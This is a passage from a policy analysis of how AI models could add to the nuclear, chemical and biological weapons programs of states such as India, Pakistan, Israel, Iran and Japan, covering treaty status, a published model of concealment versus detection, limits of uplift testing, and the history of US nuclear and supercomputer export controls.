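India and Pakistan are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but are ordinary members of the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Iran belongs to all three treaties, though other governments dispute its record. Only Israel is outside all three. It has signed but not ratified the chemical convention, which obliges it only not to defeat that treaty's purpose. Staying outside the biological or chemical convention is not evidence that a state has those weapons. Israel has given regional reasons for waiting, and neighbouring Egypt has not signed the chemical convention.

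Chemical inspections have often revealed things that diplomacy missed. In 1992 India and Pakistan declared to each other that they had no chemical weapons, but in 1997 India disclosed about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent in the formal declaration it had to make after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention also bars members from selling certain listed chemicals to non-members, including Israel. This ban is probably the closest existing model for an AI access rule based on membership.

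Private companies' duties are also clearer for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones. The chemical convention requires each member to make its bans binding on people and companies under its own criminal law, and the biological convention requires members to prevent prohibited work on their territory. American export rules are also broader for these weapons. The licence requirement for nuclear explosive work exempts a list of friendly countries, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) applied the chemical and biological requirement to weapons "in or by any country or destination, worldwide".

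Sorting states this way works worst for biology, which matters most for the current thresholds. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, because the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001. A developer therefore can't tell from a state's membership whether it is complying. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's original sponsors, and after joining it ran the largest biological weapons program in history. A state's treaty status is also a poor guide to the risk from groups outside its government. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the sarin it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 without any help from Japan's government.

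If a developer offered a less filtered model only to vetted biodefence laboratories in states that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, an Israeli laboratory working on anthrax vaccines would not qualify, because Israel never signed it. An Iranian laboratory would qualify, but sanctions bar American companies from serving it anyway. In practice, the rule would exclude only the Israeli laboratory of the two.

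## Sorting states by how much AI would add to their programs

A treaty rule would exclude the Israeli laboratory and admit the Iranian one regardless of what either would learn from the model. Another approach is to treat a state as relevant to a weapons threshold in proportion to how much a model would add to its program. Advice on warhead design adds little for a government that already employs good warhead designers, or for one that has no plutonium or enriched uranium to put in a warhead. On this view, the states to worry about have nearly everything they need but lack something a model can supply.

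Sorting states this way follows closely from the definition of uplift. Anthropic's current threshold for new chemical and biological weapons applies similar reasoning to teams, since a model reaches it by replacing a specialist the team lacks. No developer is known to have applied the reasoning to countries. A company that tried would have to estimate how far each country could get without the model and how much further it could get with it. The first estimate is much harder to make.

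### Stages and obstacles

A nuclear weapons program has to obtain fissile material, design a warhead, use tests or simulations to gain confidence that the design works, and build missiles or aircraft to deliver it. If the program violates a treaty or might provoke an attack, it also has to stay hidden until it is finished.

Knowledge helps much more with some of these stages than with others. Producing material takes large plants and usually years of operation, while design depends mostly on expertise. Simulation needs computers and software, but also data from real explosions, which nuclear-armed states keep secret. Many countries build rockets openly for space launches or conventional armies. Concealment depends partly on what other governments are looking for.

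The Khan network sold Libya warhead design documents and centrifuge equipment, but when Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its program, it was still far from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. A language model that explained the documents perfectly would hardly have changed the outcome.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that enrichment and reprocessing produce detectable emissions or need large buildings, while the final work on a weapon can be done in small laboratories. AI help with hiding an enrichment or reprocessing plant could therefore matter more than help with design work that outsiders would probably miss anyway.

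### What holds up each of five states

Open sources seldom explicitly rank a program's obstacles, so the table's entries are inferences from public estimates of stocks, tests and missiles, including those of Kristensen and Korda and of Levite and Dalton. Another analyst could reasonably fill in some cells differently.

| State | Main obstacle | Knowledge, material or political choice | Likely effect of expert advice on design alone |
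|---|---|---|---|
| India | Few past tests to check newer designs against; missiles with several warheads | Knowledge, because of a political choice not to test | Some refinement |
| Pakistan | Output of fissile material and missiles | Material and industry | Small effect on the size of the arsenal |
| Israel | An open test would end official ambiguity | Political choice | Unknown |
| Iran | Recovering its uranium and working without being attacked | Material and political choice; perhaps knowledge since 2025 | Could shorten the last stage if it recovers the uranium |
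| Japan | No decision to build | Political choice | Saves months at most |

India has warheads and the people who designed them, but it has not tested since 1998. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had worked on the 1998 tests, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its planned yield. India's atomic energy officials rejected this. If he was right, India lacks test data that a language model trained on public text could not supply. A tool that improved India's simulations might still help it get more from the data it has.

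Pakistan's obstacles are more industrial. It has enough highly enriched uranium for around 200 first-generation weapons and an arsenal of about 170, so its output of material and launchers probably limits how fast the arsenal can grow. American officials have long believed that China gave Pakistan a warhead design in the early 1980s. If they are right, a chatbot's explanation of the basics would add little to what Pakistan has known for four decades.

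Israel's obstacle to testing is mostly self-imposed, because an acknowledged test would end its policy of nuclear ambiguity. Better simulation could therefore in principle be more useful to Israel than to a state that is willing to test, but outsiders don't know how good its simulations already are. Many analysts suspect that a flash a US satellite recorded over the southern oceans in 1979 was a test with Israeli involvement, but the question is still open.

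Iran's position has changed most. Its most immediate obstacle is fissile material, since nobody outside Iran can say how much of its 60% enriched uranium it could recover. Expertise may also be scarcer since Israeli strikes killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025, so an AI model that could do some of their work would matter more than before. Whether Iran builds a weapon also depends on political choice. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2026), a network of European research institutes, describes a national doctrine that favours eliminating weapons of mass destruction, draws on the experience of the war with Iraq, and has support in Islamic jurisprudence. Yet Iran's program has caused concern since 2003, and the IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort on weapons-related work before the end of 2003. The best-known religious ruling against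 nuclear weapons came from Ali Khamenei, and nobody outside Iran can be sure how far it binds his successors.

Japan has plutonium, rocket engineers and powerful computers. Its leaders have not decided to build a bomb, and an AI model cannot make that decision for them. If they did decide, a model might shorten the design work, but Levite and Dalton already expect the whole effort to take only months. A shorter effort would, however, give allies, neighbours and inspectors less time to react.

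AI can still matter where the obstacle is political. Allison and Herzog draw on earlier work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argued that proliferation needs both a willing government and an opportunity. If a project looks cheaper and easier to hide, some governments that had ruled it out may reconsider. Politicians in Seoul who already argue for nuclear latency would have a stronger case if their engineers told them the design work had become routine.

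### A first weapon and a better one

Uplift means different things for a state with no bomb and a state with 170. For the state with no bomb, the natural measure is time to a first usable weapon. For the nuclear-armed state, it is a mixture of the number of warheads, their reliability, the range and accuracy of the missiles, and the chance that enough weapons would survive an attack. There is no common unit for comparing a first weapon built three months sooner with a ten per cent improvement in reliability. Anyone who ranks Japan against India on one scale has to judge how bad each result would be, and testing the model cannot settle that.

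A state's first nuclear weapon is usually a worse outcome than an improvement to an existing arsenal, as critics of a single rule argue, but the danger of an improvement depends heavily on the state's rivals. A more accurate Indian missile may add little to India's capability but seriously worry Pakistan, whose generals could respond by preparing to launch earlier. Measuring uplift only by what the recipient gains would miss this danger.

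AI could add the most to a weapons program in states with competent nuclear engineers who have never designed a weapon, such as Japan, South Korea, Germany and Canada. A team with almost no relevant training may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, while a national weapons laboratory may already know the answers.

The grading is also politically awkward because it favours states that already have the bomb. India could argue that a model adds almost nothing to its arsenal and so it should have full access, while Japan would face restrictions because it had kept its promise not to build a bomb. The treaty rule would instead restrict India and give Japan full access. A defender of uplift grading could answer that the purpose is to prevent harm, not to reward good behaviour, and that Japan would lose only answers about weapons design, which its civil industry does not need. That reply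 works for narrow filters but is much weaker if the restriction covers a whole model or a shipment of chips.

### AI in existing nuclear forces

There is more public evidence about AI in existing arsenals than about AI in the making of first weapons, and most of it concerns the United States. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) covers delivery systems and command and control as well as the weapons themselves. Lin sees AI making maintenance and operational planning more efficient, but with serious risks that come partly from the nature of machine learning. These gains matter to a state that has bombers and missile crews to manage but are of little use to one working towards its first weapon.

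*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a SIPRI survey, collects official, technical, media and industry reports on AI in the three countries' nuclear forces. For the United States, Saalman found AI in the modelling and simulation that the NNSA uses to keep its warheads reliable, and in work on new materials, design, manufacturing and monitoring. The agreement that put OpenAI's models on the Venado supercomputer was part of a wider one under which up to 15,000 national laboratory scientists were to use the company's models. In November 2025 a White House order launched the Genesis Mission, which extends the NNSA's AI work and covers nuclear fission and fusion.

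Saalman found much less on the record for India. Official sources mostly discuss civil nuclear plants or possible future uses, and India's AI task forces and envoys avoid discussing nuclear weapons. A 2018 defence ministry task force listed nuclear warfare among the areas for AI but gave no details. The strongest Indian evidence is from February 2025, when the director of the Defence Research and Development Laboratory said it was using AI to streamline the production of missiles, including the Agni and Prithvi families that carry nuclear warheads. Saalman cites a single report on an Indian defence news site for this statement.

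She describes how AI could help with missiles from early design to final assembly by predicting their performance, spotting flaws and suggesting improvements. She also points to image processing on India's Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons, and to systems that monitor warships. She is less sure about older aircraft such as the Mirage 2000. The missiles that India is equipping with several warheads are not thought to use AI for that purpose, although AI may help with manoeuvring and target selection.

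If the director's statement is accurate, AI is helping India at the delivery stage, where its program still has work to do. But the tools are probably specialised software that India's own engineers trained on their own production data. Restricting Claude or ChatGPT would not take such tools away, though restricting chips might slow their development. Saalman's survey would also mislead a company that used it to measure uplift, because the United States appears to gain most from AI only by publishing most about it. The survey does not cover Pakistan or Israel.

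### A race between hiding and finding

For a state without weapons, AI may matter most for concealment. In the same article, published in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025, Allison and Herzog model a race between technologies that help a state hide a nuclear program, such as AI models, 3D printing and simulation software, and technologies that help others find it, such as satellites, environmental sampling and automated analysis of trade records.

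Their Relative Advantage Index is simply one score minus the other:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The index is P, the ability to hide a program in year t, minus D, the ability to detect it. A positive index favours the hiding state. Allison and Herzog set P at 20 and D at 50 in 2025, so the index starts at −30. The units are abstract, and they chose the values to reflect a common view that the detectors are well ahead.

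P then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because even an excellent design assistant cannot produce uranium or change the laws of physics. D rises in steps, by 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven, because governments have tended to improve detection after a shock. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991 led to the additional protocol.

The index determines the chance that others detect a new program. Detection is nearly certain when its score is far ahead, about 50% likely when the two scores are equal, and never less than 10% likely. Allison and Herzog count about ten technologically advanced NPT members that understand the whole fuel cycle but have no weapons. They give each a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret program, or 5% a year for the group. As a check, they note that the two secret efforts known to have begun since 1991,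 in Iran and Syria, work out to about 6% a year.

The expected number of undetected attempts over ten years is

R = ∫₀¹⁰ λ(t) × [1 − Pr(t)] dt

where λ is the yearly rate of attempts and Pr is the chance of detection. The probability of at least one undetected attempt is then 1 − e^(−R).

They ran this for three speeds of AI progress. Under "Limited AI", the ability to hide doubles every 36 months at first, the recent pace of technologies such as 3D printing. Under "Disruptive AI", it doubles every 25 months, about the gap between the releases of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3. Under "Transformative AI", it doubles every seven months, as some AI capabilities were doing in 2025. They ran each speed with ordinary detection and with a "moonshot" of three large detection upgrades in years one, three and six. Finally, they added opportunism, in which the rate of attempts rises to as much as four times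 its normal level once hiding is far ahead of detection.

| AI progress | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Each figure is the probability of at least one undetected attempt in ten years. With limited AI and ordinary detection, detection stays ahead for a little over six years. Early investment in detection nearly removes the risk if AI improves slowly, but has almost no effect if AI improves very fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fast case governments would gain more from controlling models and exports, or from reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

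The estimates depend heavily on how often states try. If they try at a rate of 5% a year and the chance of detection never falls below 10%, the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade cannot exceed 0.45, which means at most a 36% chance of at least one. The fastest scenario already reaches 33%, so even a far more capable AI would barely raise the probability at that rate of attempts. The jump to 76% comes entirely from the political assumption that more governments would try. Allison and Herzog say they chose the size of that increase for plausibility because there is no precedent.

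The growth rate of P is another weak point. Its doubling times are based on the spread of manufacturing tools and the progress of general AI models. But a model that gets better at mathematics may not make a centrifuge hall proportionally easier to hide, and the simulation cannot test whether it does. The simulation also fixes each attempt's probability of detection when the attempt begins, although a real program would have to stay hidden for years, during which detection might improve.

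Allison and Herzog also give inconsistent estimates of how much the 10% floor matters. In one passage they say that raising it to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but elsewhere they say that lowering it from 25% to 5% adds only about a quarter. Their equations support the smaller effect. When hiding is far ahead of detection, raising the floor from 10% to 15% cuts the chance of escaping detection from 90% to 85%.

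They do not present the index as a forecast, and they acknowledge that it leaves out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics. Because of those omissions, the simulation cannot be used to rank states such as Japan and Iran. All ten or so states in the calculation have the same 0.5% chance, so a country under attack would count the same as one with an American security guarantee. India, Pakistan and Israel do not appear among the possible new proliferators because they already have weapons. The simulation is still informative about when better detection stops being enough.

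### Whether models can replace expertise

Allison and Herzog's faster scenarios rest on the idea that language models may soon replace the experts a state needs to design and conceal a bomb. They cite Kaplow and Musto's 2025 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, among other works, for this claim. They are particularly concerned with tacit knowledge, the practical skill that specialists learn by doing and rarely write down. Commercial pressure also makes this substitution more likely, because developers want models that are good at mathematics, coding and science for any use.

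The political scientist Alexander Montgomery is more doubtful. As Allison and Herzog summarise his view, states may struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programs, as they did with earlier complex machinery that required experienced workers and competent institutions. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is cheap and widespread, so many states will already have people who use it well. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of the army's drone units. That example shows how fast civilian skills can move into a military, but it is less helpful on fissile material, which hobbyists don't produce.

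Pan and Cheng, by contrast, think that the main new danger comes from non-state groups, and that traditional controls on governments may prove adequate for weapons work that governments already oversee. AI can also strengthen those controls. They report that two American laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Sandia, are developing a model to detect anomalies in data from reprocessing plants, which could alert IAEA inspectors to a possible diversion. American agencies also use AI to look for covert production of nuclear material, illicit purchases and research that might serve a weapons program.

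Such tools would help most with Japan, whose reprocessing plants are under inspection. Pan and Cheng's confidence in state controls does not apply well to India, Pakistan and Israel, because those controls have never covered their weapons work.

Bajema and Zarka (2026) judge that AI does not yet amount to a revolution in the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Their paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, *Revolution or Evolution?*, drew on a year-long technical study. They separate what actors could do with AI from what they intend to do, and they think barriers remain along the routes to a weapon. The study looked five to ten years ahead, so it doesn't rule out the faster scenarios.

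### Tests on novices and tests on states

Better evidence would come from testing the models themselves. Public results on nuclear work are thin, and they reveal little about state teams.

OpenAI's changing treatment of nuclear risk shows how unsettled the testing is. The company stopped tracking nuclear and radiological threats in April 2025, explaining in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that such areas could pose risks of severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI was still developing better tests and threat models, which are accounts of who might cause harm and how. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to meet Californian and European rules. But a company without a finished nuclear threat model has no basis for saying that a new product would help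 Pakistan more than Japan.

Governments are better placed to test because they can use classified information. Saalman records that in November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a cross-government task force to research and test models for their effects on national security. In June 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would fold the institute into what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Detailed results on nuclear questions are unlikely to become public because they would reveal which answers were right. The 96% figure for Anthropic's nuclear classifier measures how well the filter works, not how much a model would have helped the person asking.

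Randomised trials are the best-controlled uplift tests, but even their conditions differ greatly from those of a state program. The February 2026 trial had novices work in a biology laboratory, which is a sensible way to study thresholds for people with basic training. A national weapons program employs specialists, works in a different field, and has a larger budget and more time. Its staff can also consult classified records and colleagues.

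How much a model helps novices does not show how much it would help such a team. A model might help beginners greatly by explaining what every specialist knows, but be useless to specialists. Or it might not help beginners, who cannot follow its advice at the bench, but save experts months because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. A closer test would give a related but harmless problem to experienced nuclear engineers who have never designed a weapon, and compare those who have the model with those who don't. The results would be somewhat relevant to Japan, but less so to India, whose experts start from secret data.

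### The missing baseline

The main objection to sorting states this way is that developers lack the secret information it requires. In a randomised trial, a control group shows what people can do without the model, but no such group exists for Pakistan. A developer can measure what its model knows, but to calculate uplift it would also need to know what Pakistani designers already know and which problem is holding them up.

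Governments with intelligence services know more, but their estimates have been badly wrong. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, and in 2003 American and British intelligence wrongly claimed that Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons. American officials also avoid confirming that Israel has a nuclear arsenal, so they could hardly give a company a written assessment of its weak points.

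Defenders of uplift grading can reply that a company doesn't need to know everything, because it could grade the help instead of the state. It would ask whether an answer goes beyond the open literature and whether it concerns a stage that knowledge can speed up. That is workable, and cleared reviewers could do much of it. But this filter would treat every country alike, so it would amount to the single rule for every state program.

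A second reply is to let governments sort the states. A company could describe what its model can do, and officials could decide privately which countries would gain most. This would keep secret information within government, but nobody outside could check whether Washington had judged Israel by its nuclear program or by its friendship with the United States, which was the complaint about sorting by alliance.

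The remaining option is to sort states roughly, using public facts. Inspectors' reports and outside estimates are good enough to separate states with neither fissile material nor a known warhead, states with material but no known warhead, and states with both. A developer could then apply its strictest checks on weapons design to users in the second group, where design help is most likely to be what a program lacks. This sorting would be quick, but it would put Japan in the same group as Iran, since both have fissile material and no known warhead.

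## Whether partners stay reliable and whether denial works

Sorting states by alliance works only if partners stay partners and keep what they receive to themselves. Treating Japan differently from Iran because Japan is an American ally assumes that it will remain one, and Iran was also a close American partner until 1979. Restricting some states also assumes that restrictions slow weapons work. Suppliers have faced both questions before with India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran, over reactors, military aid and computers.

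### India, Iran and Pakistan as partners

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, an aid scheme for Asian countries. *Exporting Disaster*, on the Indian anti-nuclear website DiaNuke, puts the cost at about $17 million and says Canada paid $9.5 million of it. The United States supplied the heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. The reactor, named CIRUS after Canada, India and the United States, started up in July 1960. IAEA safeguards did not exist when Canada sold it, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, so the two suppliers relied on India's promise to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes.

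In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) called India the only country to have exploded a bomb made from materials it had imported for peaceful use. CIRUS later produced much of the plutonium in India's weapons stockpile.

The suppliers had some warning. Canadian inspectors who visited the reactor in June 1968 saw data suggesting that India was heading towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India’s nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). Before the test, American officials could not tell whether India had decided to carry one out. The Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* describes an intelligence post-mortem that found each agency had assumed another was looking for hard evidence of India's intentions.

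The United States signed a civil nuclear agreement with the Shah's government in Iran in 1957 and supplied a research reactor in Tehran, which started up in 1967 on weapons-grade uranium fuel. Iran joined the NPT as a founding member in 1970. In 1974 the Shah announced plans for about 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power, and the Ford administration was willing to discuss reprocessing with him. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained Iranian nuclear engineers. The 1979 revolution replaced the Shah's government and ended the partnership, but the reactor and many of the engineers remained in Iran.

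Iran later admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had used the Tehran reactor in undeclared experiments to separate plutonium between 1988 and 1993. In 2010 it began enriching uranium to nearly 20%, saying it needed fuel for the same reactor. American help gave a later, hostile government some trained staff, a place to experiment and an excuse to enrich. It did not give Iran a route to a bomb, because the amounts of plutonium were tiny and Iran's centrifuge program came from elsewhere.

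Pakistan's case reflects worst on the supplier, because Washington knew about its partner's secret enrichment plant. The United States cut off most aid over the plant in April 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became the main route for American help to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress agreed to set aside the ban, and the Reagan administration offered Pakistan a six-year, $3.2 billion package and sold it 40 F-16 fighters.

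Under a 1985 law, the Pressler Amendment, aid to Pakistan could continue only if the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this every year until 1989, while Pakistan kept enriching uranium. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify it and most aid stopped. Pakistan's program had changed much less than America's need for Pakistan. A US official deciding whether a useful partner may have a restricted AI model would face similar pressure to accept a doubtful assurance.

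These three cases are well known because they went badly. Japan and West Germany received a great deal of American nuclear help and built no weapons. South Korea started a secret weapons program in the early 1970s but gave it up under American pressure, and France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant. Taiwan shut down a research reactor in 1988 after a scientist defected to the United States with evidence of weapons work. Washington had leverage over South Korea and Taiwan because both depended on it for their defence. It had less leverage over Pakistan in the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help. An alliance therefore gives some protection against proliferation, but mainly while the partner is the more dependent side.

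### Help that reached a third state

A reliable partner can still pass on what it receives, or fail to stop its citizens from doing so. In the early 1970s, A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company that did research for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment group. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The three governments had not meant to help any of these four countries.

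The warhead documents that Libya bought seem to have taken a similar route. They were reportedly Chinese, which fits the American belief that China gave Pakistan a design in the early 1980s. Khan confessed on television in 2004 and denied that Pakistan's government had been involved, but he later contradicted himself. If he acted alone, a supplier would have had to judge one well-placed engineer's honesty as well as a state's intentions.

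Pakistan's defence pact with Saudi Arabia, signed in September 2025, may extend Pakistan's nuclear deterrence to the Saudis. The joint statement does not mention nuclear weapons, but Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Mohammad Asif, said the day after the signing that its nuclear capabilities "will be made available" to Saudi Arabia (Davenport 2025, *Pakistan Extends Nuclear Deterrence to Saudi Arabia*). A Saudi analyst with government ties called nuclear deterrence integral to the deal and said Pakistan remembered that the Saudis had financed its nuclear program. If the officials' remarks are accurate, Pakistan is the first nuclear-armed state outside the NPT to make such a promise.

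The pact makes it harder to estimate the effects of uplift to Pakistan, because a more reliable or longer-range Pakistani missile might now protect, or threaten, more countries. It is not evidence that Pakistan will give Saudi Arabia a weapon or a design. Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT and has no plant to make fissile material. But the Saudi crown prince has said that his country would match an Iranian bomb, and Pakistan, an ally with tested warheads, would be an obvious place to look for help.

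### What American exporters sold before the tiers

The best record of denial concerns computers, because American officials had to decide each licence separately. In May 1994 Joseph Kelley testified to the Senate for Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office. His testimony, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Kelley 1994), covered goods that had civil uses but could also help to make nuclear explosives or the material for them. Most of the licences were for computers. The sensitive buyers in the last column are organisations that were involved in making nuclear explosives or their material, or that officials suspected of it.

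| State | Licence applications, fiscal years 1988–92 | Approved | Denied | Approvals for sensitive buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3,978 | 77% | 1.7% | 202 of 317 |
| Pakistan | 808 | 80% | 3.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Israel | 6,603 | 90% | 0.7% | 880 of 1,075 |
| Iran | 721 | 51% | 11.9% | 5 of 21 |

Most of the remaining applications were pending, cancelled or returned to the exporter. Outright denial was rare, even for Iran, which had been hostile for a decade. Israel's sensitive buyers received far more licences than India's, although neither state had joined the NPT and officials believed that both had nuclear weapons programs. This pattern is more consistent with licensing based on alliances than on NPT membership.

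Kelley had no evidence that any of these exports had reached a weapons program, but he considered the 1,508 approvals for sensitive buyers in eight countries a higher risk than most others. The approved goods included two machine tools that could make critical weapon parts, which went to a military buyer involved in nuclear weapons development. In fiscal 1991 and 1992, American officials checked buyers in advance for only 2.6% of the roughly 8,000 licences that raised nuclear concerns. The United States also did not systematically verify foreign governments' assurances of peaceful use.

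### A Cray for Bangalore and the PARAM machines

India did buy one American supercomputer, a Cray for its weather service. JTA's *U.S. Refusing to Allow Sales of Supercomputers to Israel* reports that Washington accepted India's assurance that it would use the machine only to study monsoons and other weather. India seems to have kept its word. In 1992 the Times of India reported that the operators had turned away scientists who wanted to use the Cray for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles.

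A second sale failed after Bush administration officials spent two years arguing over safeguards. Cray Research had built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but India gave up waiting in December 1992, so Washington never formally refused. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reports that the machine was in Cray's Wisconsin factory, stripped for testing spare parts.

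Meanwhile India had spent about $10 million on its own machine. Within three years its engineers produced PARAM, which linked up to 256 small, easily available computers to work on one problem together. Auerbach reported that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had ordered, though far behind Cray's best. It cost about $350,000, and universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian institutes were among the buyers. India could use PARAM in its nuclear program without anyone's permission, and could sell it to Iran, Iraq or Libya.

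Supporters and opponents of the export controls both said that India's decision to build its own supercomputer proved them right. Cray's director of international trade said the US government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a group that campaigned against such exports, said that India's having to build its own machine "vindicates our policy". Later evidence supports Milhollin somewhat more than the evidence available in 1993 did. In 1998 American officials believed, though they had not been able to test it, that India's machine, PARAM, ran at about 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the measure that export rules used). PARAM also used American microprocessors, so India had got around the controls on finished supercomputers but still depended on American parts.

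### Israeli universities

Israel had more trouble buying supercomputers than the high approval rate in Kelley's figures suggests. Technion, a technical university in Haifa, had been seeking a Cray since 1988, and the Weizmann Institute an IBM machine since early 1989. Technion offered to let American officials inspect its computer unannounced at any time, but Washington refused. A Pentagon-sponsored study in 1987 had found that Technion was helping to design the part of a nuclear missile that re-enters the atmosphere.

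In November 1994 the Clinton administration relented, after months of argument among five federal agencies that the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* describes. At working level, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the arms control agency opposed selling a Cray to a network of Israeli universities, while Commerce and State supported it. The Energy Department then voted for the Cray but still opposed the smaller machines, reasoning that scientists could more easily hide weapons calculations on a computer in their own building. The National Security Council approved the sale. Tel Aviv University was to get a Cray of 5,225 MTOPS and an IBM machine of 6,796, more than three times what officials later thought PARAM could do.

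Under the security plan for the Cray, the company's staff would have access at all times, but they would not watch the machine constantly and could not disable it if Israel diverted it. Israel could use it to design aircraft, but an expert could hardly tell air-flow calculations for an aircraft from those for a missile. One official who opposed the sale called the conditions "just a fig leaf". Critics also asked how Washington could refuse India, Pakistan or China after agreeing to the sale.

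Israel's Ministry of Defense had also asked for a Cray, for a secret site. Experts from the agencies voted against the sale in October 1995 because nobody could check how Israel would use the computer, which ran at 2,625 MTOPS. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reported that officials approved the sale for the same site a few months later, because a policy change meant that computers below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a security plan.

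### Four tiers of countries

That policy change was part of a general overhaul in January 1996. The Clinton administration divided the world into four tiers and set a computer performance limit for each, above which an exporter needed a licence. The limits below come from GAO's reports of 1998, 2000 and 2002.

| Tier | Countries | Limit, January 1996 (MTOPS) | Limit, August 2000 | Limit, January 2002 |
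|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | None | None | None |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and central and eastern Europe, including South Korea | 10,000 | 45,000 | None |
| 3 | India, Pakistan, Israel, China, Russia and about 45 others | 7,000 for civilian buyers; 2,000 for military or weapons-related buyers | 28,000 for all | 190,000 |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and others | Sales essentially prohibited | Same | Same |

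India, Pakistan and Israel were therefore in the same tier for years, whatever their relations with Washington. Officials had placed countries by six criteria: weapons programs and other security concerns, membership of non-proliferation regimes, the quality of export controls, relations with the United States, UN sanctions and licensing history. The first four combine the reasons for sorting countries by alliance and by treaty. None of the six measured how much a faster computer would add to a country's weapons.

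GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the government had never assessed that threat. A former Pentagon official said his department had not done so because nobody had asked it to. The administration relied on a Stanford University study, whose principal author said the government had too little data on how other countries used such computers. The new limits also made exporters decide whether a buyer was civilian. Licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

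Congress responded with a law requiring exporters to notify the government of any proposed sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Agencies then had ten days to object. According to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, they let most of 938 proposed exports go ahead without a licence. By then Commerce had visited 104 of the 390 computers exported in fiscal 1998 and was satisfied with all of them. But these visits mainly confirm where a computer is and give only limited information about what its owner runs on it.

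Between 1993 and 2002 presidents raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold, to 190,000 MTOPS, which is less than a modern smartphone can do. They mostly justified the increases by saying that faster machines would soon be on sale everywhere. For the last increase, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten companies the White House had named was making such a machine. By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with another measure, but the most powerful computers still needed a licence for export to India, Pakistan and Israel, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

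### Whether denial delayed any weapon

GAO never measured a delay to any country's weapons. The closest evidence is a June 1998 Energy Department study, which GAO summarised in its companion report of September 1998, also titled *Export Controls*. The department found that the value of a fast computer depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether the designers had good test data. China stood to gain most, particularly if a test ban prevented it from exploding more devices. India and Pakistan had tested weeks before the department finished the study, and it thought their new data might let them make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Personal computers were enough for a country building its first, simple weapon.

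Denying India supercomputers probably did not delay its first weapon, since it had tested one in 1974, before the dispute began, but it may have limited later improvements. Better simulation might have helped with the thermonuclear device whose 1998 yield K. Santhanam disputed, but nobody has shown that it would have, or that the missing Cray made a difference. Before May 1998 India had data from only one explosion, which would have limited the usefulness of a faster computer.

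Denial also became less effective once customers learned to link ordinary machines, as PARAM's designers had done. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the export control system ineffective because licences applied to single computers. Buyers could connect unrestricted machines to reach about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for tier 3. One of the report's photographs shows such a cluster at an Indian research centre, and an Indian organisation on the US Entity List was advertising its own cluster design.

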